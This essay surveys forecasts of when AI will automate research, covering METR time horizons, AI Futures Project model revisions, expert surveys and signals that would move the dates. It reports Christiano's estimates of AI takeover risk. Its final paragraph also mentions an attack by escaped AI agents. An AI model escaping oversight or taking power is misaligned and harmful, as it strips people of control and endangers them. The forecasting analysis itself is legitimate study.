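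In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous writer titotal criticised the calculations behind the scenario, including a version of the model in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Such a curve reaches an infinite horizon after ten times the length of the first doubling, so it gives an early date almost regardless of the evidence. For example, with a first doubling of 3.6 months, an agent with a 40-hour horizon reaches a horizon of one working year in 16 months. An agent that can only do one-second tasks gets there in 33 months, although its starting horizon is 144,000 times shorter. titotal also criticised how the model handled the help that AI gives researchers before it can replace them.

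In his reply, Lifland conceded some errors. He revised the model but defended a curve that bends upwards. An AI that can do anything a person can, for as long as necessary, has no limit on its horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This is a good reason to expect a bend eventually, but it does not show that the bend has begun, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last rather than 2% less.

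In December 2025 the group replaced the model with one that starts with the computing power available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, and estimates how much an Automated Coder would need. In this model, AI speeds up software progress as it gets better at coding and at choosing experiments, which brings the next improvement sooner. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

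The dates moved earlier again in April. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The group had originally relied on METR's time horizons to judge how close that milestone was. By August it was also using AI companies' revenue and *uplift* (how much more productive AI makes their researchers). The dates hardly changed, but the group said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was somewhat more confident in them.

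### The November revision

Three months later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) in 2027. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo previously put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50% and that Lifland's median was about 2030. The new dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

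The group reached its dates by several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
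| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods give dates that are closer together than the evidence justifies, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if METR mistook a one-off jump for a trend, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

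The February date deserves the least weight. When an event happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong. Keeping only the few simulated futures that match the event assumes that the model is right and the event was just unlikely. Lifland and colleagues found that adding a second condition, that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, moved the predicted dates later. They explored several reasons for the model's failure without reaching a firm conclusion, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

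The original dates may also have been right. The December 2025 model gave later dates largely because it expected less help from AI before full automation, and METR's finding suggests that this help has come early. titotal could still be right that the old model was badly built, since a badly built model can produce dates that are close to correct.

### How doubling the pace leads to a date in 2027

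The day after METR's report, Cotra reached a similar date with a much simpler argument. She wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Suppose the pace of progress doubles each time AI improves by a fixed amount, and the first doubling took a year. The next improvement of that size would take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Together, these later improvements would take one more year.

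The result depends heavily on how much progress has really sped up. Under the same assumptions, if progress became *a* times as fast over the first year, the runaway comes 1/(*a* − 1) years after that year ends.

| Increase in pace after one year | Further wait | Date, counting from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 months | April 2027 |
| 2 times | 12 months | October 2027 |
| 1.7 times | 17 months | Early 2028 |
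| 1.4 times | 30 months | Spring 2029 |
| 1.3 times | 40 months | Early 2030 |

Every row in the table falls within METR's range of uncertainty. The 1.4 figure is close to Toby Ord's estimate after allowing for the jump that came with Mythos.

The calculation also ignores the growing difficulty of research, which Cotra tries to account for. If researchers' work and computing for experiments matter equally, the rate of new ideas grows with the square root of the work, so doubling or tripling it takes four to nine times as much work. She estimates that sustaining the new pace now requires about ten times as much work, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. This agreement slightly supports METR's estimate. Because research keeps getting harder, uplift must keep rising just to hold the pace steady, so another year of acceleration is far from guaranteed.

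### Forecasts from outside the group

Paul Christiano arrived at similar dates. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. If developers went as fast as they could, he put the chance of a takeover at roughly even. He said these estimates don't come from a quantitative model. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance on the podcast that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year.

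Christiano draws an analogy with mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks a burst of AI results in October surpassed the previous decade's, and that he asks what would happen if machine learning had a similar month. He acknowledges that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power. A computer can check a proof in a formal language, while an idea for training a better model may need weeks of expensive experiments, so the analogy is stronger for generating ideas than for testing them quickly.

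Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The date could slip if computing power runs short around 2028 or if AI can't keep learning on the job. He says that neither he nor anyone else knows how quickly AI will improve itself.

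OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast from someone with no financial stake, because it reflects what the company is trying to do, and investors may like an ambitious target.

Large panels give later dates. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first "general AI system" in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by then (half of 80%). On the same assumption, superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, gave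 2047. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

Naam rejects the case for imminent superintelligence because of the gap he found between benchmarks and real work. Mother Jones reports that other critics point out that recent progress came with enormous increases in money and computing power, and those increases may not continue. They also doubt that better AI researchers would be enough to cause runaway growth. These critics can accept that AI will surpass people in many fields and still reject the forecasts for 2027.

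### Which disagreements are real

The dates above differ partly because the forecasters are predicting different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers, with no deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
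| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI able to overthrow the government, with no slowdown | One in three within a year |
| Alexander | AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system that can also control a robot | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
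| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |

The Metaculus question requires a system to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. An AI that had taken over all AI research might fail that test for lack of good robots, so a forecaster could consistently expect a SAR in 2027 and a Metaculus "general AI" in 2032. The AI Impacts survey also includes physical work, and its results depend heavily on wording. The even-odds date was 2047 when the survey asked about tasks, but 2116 when it asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so most of that 69-year difference must come from how people react to the wording.

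AI may also be able to do a job years before it is used to do it. Alexander estimates a 50% chance that more than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does at least half of them. Someone who expects AI to change the economy in the 2040s may therefore agree with someone who expects the capability in the 2030s. Some dangers can arise before AI is widely adopted, however, because an attacker needs only one copy of a capable model.

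Deliberate slowdowns account for more of the difference. A group that gives a 60% chance of a SAR in 2027 if nobody slows development could put the chance below 50% once it accounts for a possible slowdown. A reader comparing headlines might think the two figures came from groups that disagree.

These adjustments cannot reconcile Lifland and colleagues' forecasts with those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The institute's definition covers non-physical occupations, much like Lifland and colleagues' white-collar milestone, but is easier to meet because it requires beating 90% of professionals rather than the best. The experts answered before METR's November report, had to allow for slowdowns, and were predicting when most of the panel would agree. Those reasons might explain a gap of several years, but hardly one of more than twenty.

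The disagreement seems to depend on whether AI can speed up AI research for long enough to overcome harder problems and limited computing power, and whether agents' skill at checkable tasks will carry over to work that needs judgement. Someone who believes both should expect dates in the next few years under any definition. Even without a lasting speedup, simple extrapolation could still give a date of mid-2028. But if the skill doesn't carry over, even a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks is a poor guide to how well agents would do in most professions.

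### How earlier forecasts have done

Cotra has now underestimated the pace of progress twice. In January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and gave an 80% chance that it would be no more than 40. In February METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had succeeded at least once on 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She concluded that her forecast was much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. That may be too high, since a 3.6-month doubling time, starting from 40 hours in September, gives about 78 hours by the end of December.

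Her colleagues were a little too cautious as well. In an informal poll in late 2025, about a dozen METR staff gave, on average, a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. METR reported at least 16 hours in May, and Todd's later estimate of 30 to 40 hours includes 32. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 as each exceeding expectations.

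Larger panels have also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

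Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. AI may now meet that standard in mathematics, but it does not in most disciplines, since agents abandon promising research ideas after one bad test.

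The grades for *AI 2027* depend on what is measured. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that AI's uplift to research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data centres had raised the average. One reply noted that AI companies' revenue had since moved ahead of the scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues found that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario, while Naam calculated that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times those on real work.

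This measure went from far behind to five months ahead in nine months. It is probably both changing very quickly and hard to estimate, because the February grade and METR's November estimate used different evidence. Whether *AI 2027* has come true or failed depends on which of its predictions is being judged.

Recent surprises have mostly come early, but the record gives a better reason to widen the range of dates than to shift its centre. Lifland's median moved about three years earlier in three months, which suggests that his previous forecast was too confident. Moving every forecast a few years earlier would be a mistake, because people who write about their errors tend to choose dramatic ones, and the forecasters here have already changed their estimates. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2027 to the end of 2029 during 2025, before his dates moved earlier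 again.

### What should move a forecast next

METR's future measurements of time horizons will test the plain extrapolation. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the time horizon would reach about 400 hours a year later if it doubled every 3.6 months, or about 130 hours if it doubled every seven months. A result near 130 hours should move the estimated date for the one-year target later, towards 2030. This applies only if the result comes from the same kind of tasks, because METR's trend has already changed once when its task suite changed.

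OpenAI's success rates on its own research matter more for forecasts of automated research. If agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 46% to 80% during 2027, the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work would be closing at the 80% level, where it looks widest, and the forecast dates should move earlier. If the 50% horizon kept growing while the 80% horizon stayed near 16 minutes, forecasts of AI replacing researchers should move later. Forecasts of network attacks should move much less, since an attacker can tolerate frequent failures.

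The filtered version of the AI Futures Model has a median of February 2027 for a SAR, so it should get somewhat less weight if there is no SAR by that spring. The other methods can't fail that early, but not having a SAR by the end of 2027 would count against nearly all of them, unless there had been a slowdown.

Whether Anthropic's pace keeps rising matters more than whether it stays high. Under the simple compounding argument, a pace of twice the old rate in October 2026 should reach four times the old rate by April 2027. If it is still about twice the old rate then, the argument for a runaway in 2027 would be seriously weakened, though fast, steady progress could still lead to a SAR by the end of that year. If it has reached four times, the estimated dates should move much earlier, particularly if spending has grown no faster than before.

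Progress on judgement should shift forecasts more than another mathematical success. Anthropic recently announced a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. If the proof holds up, it will show great ability in a field where proofs can be checked. An agent that chose a research direction, kept going after a failed experiment and convinced a paper's original authors would be better evidence that people are no longer necessary in AI research.

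A fall in investment or a shortage of chips should move dates later, especially for forecasts beyond 2028, because developers have already paid for much of the computing they will use before then. A pause in development would also move dates later. Another attack by escaped agents could move dates in both directions. If it succeeded against a well-defended target, forecasters should move their estimates of when agents will reach a given level of ability earlier, but a pause in response to the attack could delay the next agents.
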